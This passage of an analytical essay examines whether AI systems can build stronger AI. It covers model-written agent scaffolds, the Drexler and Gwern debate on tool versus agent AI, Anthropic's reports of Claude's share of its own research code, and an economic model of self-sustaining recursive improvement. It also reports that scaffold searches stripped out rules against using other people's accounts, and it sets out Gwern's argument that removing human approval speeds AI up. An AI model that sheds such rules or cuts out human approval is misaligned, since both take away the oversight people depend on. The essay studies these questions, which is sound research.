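These results may matter because they suggest that turning a model into an agent is now a cheap programming task that models can do themselves. One AFlow search cost $1.30, GPT-5.6 Sol needed only 430 lines of code to match Codex, and the hyperagents of Zhang and colleagues started from a one-line instruction. If so, a rule that lets companies release a strong model but not an agent built on it would accomplish very little, because anyone with access to the model could ask it to write the missing code.

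A sceptic can reply that these agents are wrappers around a frozen model, and that people requested them, chose the tests that scored them, and wrote the code that ran them. Without the base model, each agent is a few hundred lines of Python that can't solve a single task. On this view, no weak system has yet produced a strong successor, because the agents' ability came from weights that a company had already trained at great expense.

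I think these two readings mostly describe the same facts correctly.

They disagree about what follows, and the reason the wrapper is so easy to build bears on that disagreement. A short loop is now enough because the model itself has much of the skill needed to act over many steps. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them behave more like agents, and laboratories want this because their customers do.

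These experiments support the claim that a powerful model may lack only an agent loop, which it can write itself. They therefore don't support the more alarming claim that a weak system can produce a powerful one.

### Drexler and Gwern on whether AI development needs agents

Long before these systems existed, people disagreed about whether automated AI development would need agents, and *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that it wouldn't. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, creating benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. None of them requires competence at everything, so separate, specialised systems could do them. As these systems take over more of the work, AI development could improve recursively, with progress per hour of human effort rising without any obvious limit, even though no single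 system would be improving itself.

Drexler adds that putting all these abilities in one self-modifying agent would be harder and bring no compensating advantage. Developers with separate systems can pool data from many copies, test each part, and have independent systems check one another's work. General-purpose agents that transform themselves would therefore be "products—not components" of AI development.

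Drexler argues that agents aren't necessary, which is compatible with the claim that a non-agent could output an agent. He accepts that systems able to build AI of every kind would make dangerous agents easier to build, and he expects that someone will build them unless others actively prevent it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine fits much of this description, since it divided the work among o1, Claude and fixed software. Self-modification helped but wasn't essential, because the fixed-editor variant achieved more than half the improvement without it. The results of Group-Evolving Agents also suggest Drexler was right about the value of pooling experience.

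The experiments give less support to another of Drexler's arguments, that strong optimisation for a bounded task should make a system safer. He reasons that it removes whatever the task doesn't need and leaves a component no resources to spare for other aims. The searches by So and colleagues did remove what the score didn't need, including the rules against using other people's accounts. Such optimisation is therefore reassuring only if the score includes everything that people care about.

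The writer Gwern argues for the opposite conclusion in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, partly on economic grounds. If a person's approval takes up half the time of a process, speeding up everything else cannot make the process more than twice as fast. As the AI improves, its users therefore gain more by removing the person.

Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, and how to design itself. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Also, an agent can always decline to act, in which case it is just a tool, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

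Part of this disagreement is about what "agency" means. Gwern counts many small choices inside a program as agency, including a network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on. He also counts automated search for better network designs, but Drexler cites some of the same 2017 research as evidence of progress without agents. The rest of the disagreement is about whether a single system that makes all these choices will outperform a collection of narrower systems that people supervise.

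Meta-Harness is relevant to Gwern's point about choosing data. Its designer chose which records to read, and its median accuracy was far higher with full records than with summaries. But the comparison changed both how much information was available and who selected it. A better test would give two designers the same records, let one choose what to read, and have a fixed program choose for the other.

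The logical argument holds up poorly in practice. As Gwern acknowledges, it assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, but these searches had only a few dozen tests for each decision. GPT-5.6 Luna could have left its scaffold unchanged but made it nine points worse. The experiments have even less bearing on the economic argument, because none measured how much time people would save by giving up control.

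### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Laboratories have some self-reported evidence on that question. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Fortune*, points out that the company was preparing to go public and calling for an industry-wide pause. Fast progress would help the case for both the public offering and the pause.

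The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

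Gwern's point about slow steps helps explain why the share of code Claude writes is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. Suppose, as an invented example, that writing code took half of an engineer's time and Claude now does 80% of it instantly. The engineer still needs 60% of the original time, plus time to review Claude's code, and so finishes at most about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes.

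Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Like the searches over scaffolds, the test has a fixed score and allows many attempts, but here Claude is improving training code. That makes the test more relevant to building a successor, although training a small model faster isn't the same as making a better model.

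Claude-based agents also led a research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models at production scale.

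The company considers choosing goals the main remaining gap, and its evidence that Claude is closing this gap is weaker. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, then asked Claude for a next step. A second Claude, given the outcome of each session, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. Because the sample included only moments when a researcher had done badly, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than researchers.

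In all of this work, Claude ran as an agent, often for hours at a time. The results are therefore evidence about agents helping to build AI, and they provide little evidence about passive models that output agents.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Faster AI research produces better AI, which can speed up research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. They call such acceleration self-sustaining.

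In their basic model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as it takes less compute to reach a given level of ability. C is the ability of AI systems, and Ȧ is the rate at which A improves. An elasticity ε(Y, X) is the percentage change in Y when X rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1

The first term covers the effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, it is well below 1 because good ideas become harder to find. The product of the two elasticities covers the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Because the elasticities are multiplied, a low value for either weakens the whole loop. For example, AI might write experiments much faster while the number of chips available to run them stays the same. So even fully automating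 research would not guarantee that progress accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the feedback to sustain itself. Since the launch of coding agents, the actual increase has been around 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback isn't currently strong enough but appears to be strengthening, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

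A return of 9% against a threshold of 15% gives the loop a strength of 0.6. If the strength stayed at 0.6, an increase in outside effort would eventually produce 2.5 times as much algorithmic progress as it would without help from AI (1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5). But without further growth in outside effort, progress would gradually slow.

The paper calls the 9% a back-of-the-envelope figure. It depends on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so the true figure is lower if those reports overstate the speedup. The paper also warns that AI could improve at research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed a similar effect on a small scale, as the scaffold developed on Polyglot greatly helped the model it was tuned for but hardly helped Claude.

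The searches over scaffolds cover only a small part of this loop, because the base model's weights never change. Their gains levelled off, as expected from a loop with a strength below 1. But the gains would also have levelled off if the searches had found the easy improvements first, or if the benchmark had left little room for more.

The time each round of improvement takes is a further limit. In the most extreme case, ability would grow towards infinity within a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that this can happen only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed roughly four hours for each new agent, and even a better agent had to attempt the same benchmark tasks to be evaluated. Training a new base model takes far longer, so a loop that also changed the model's weights would be slower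 still.
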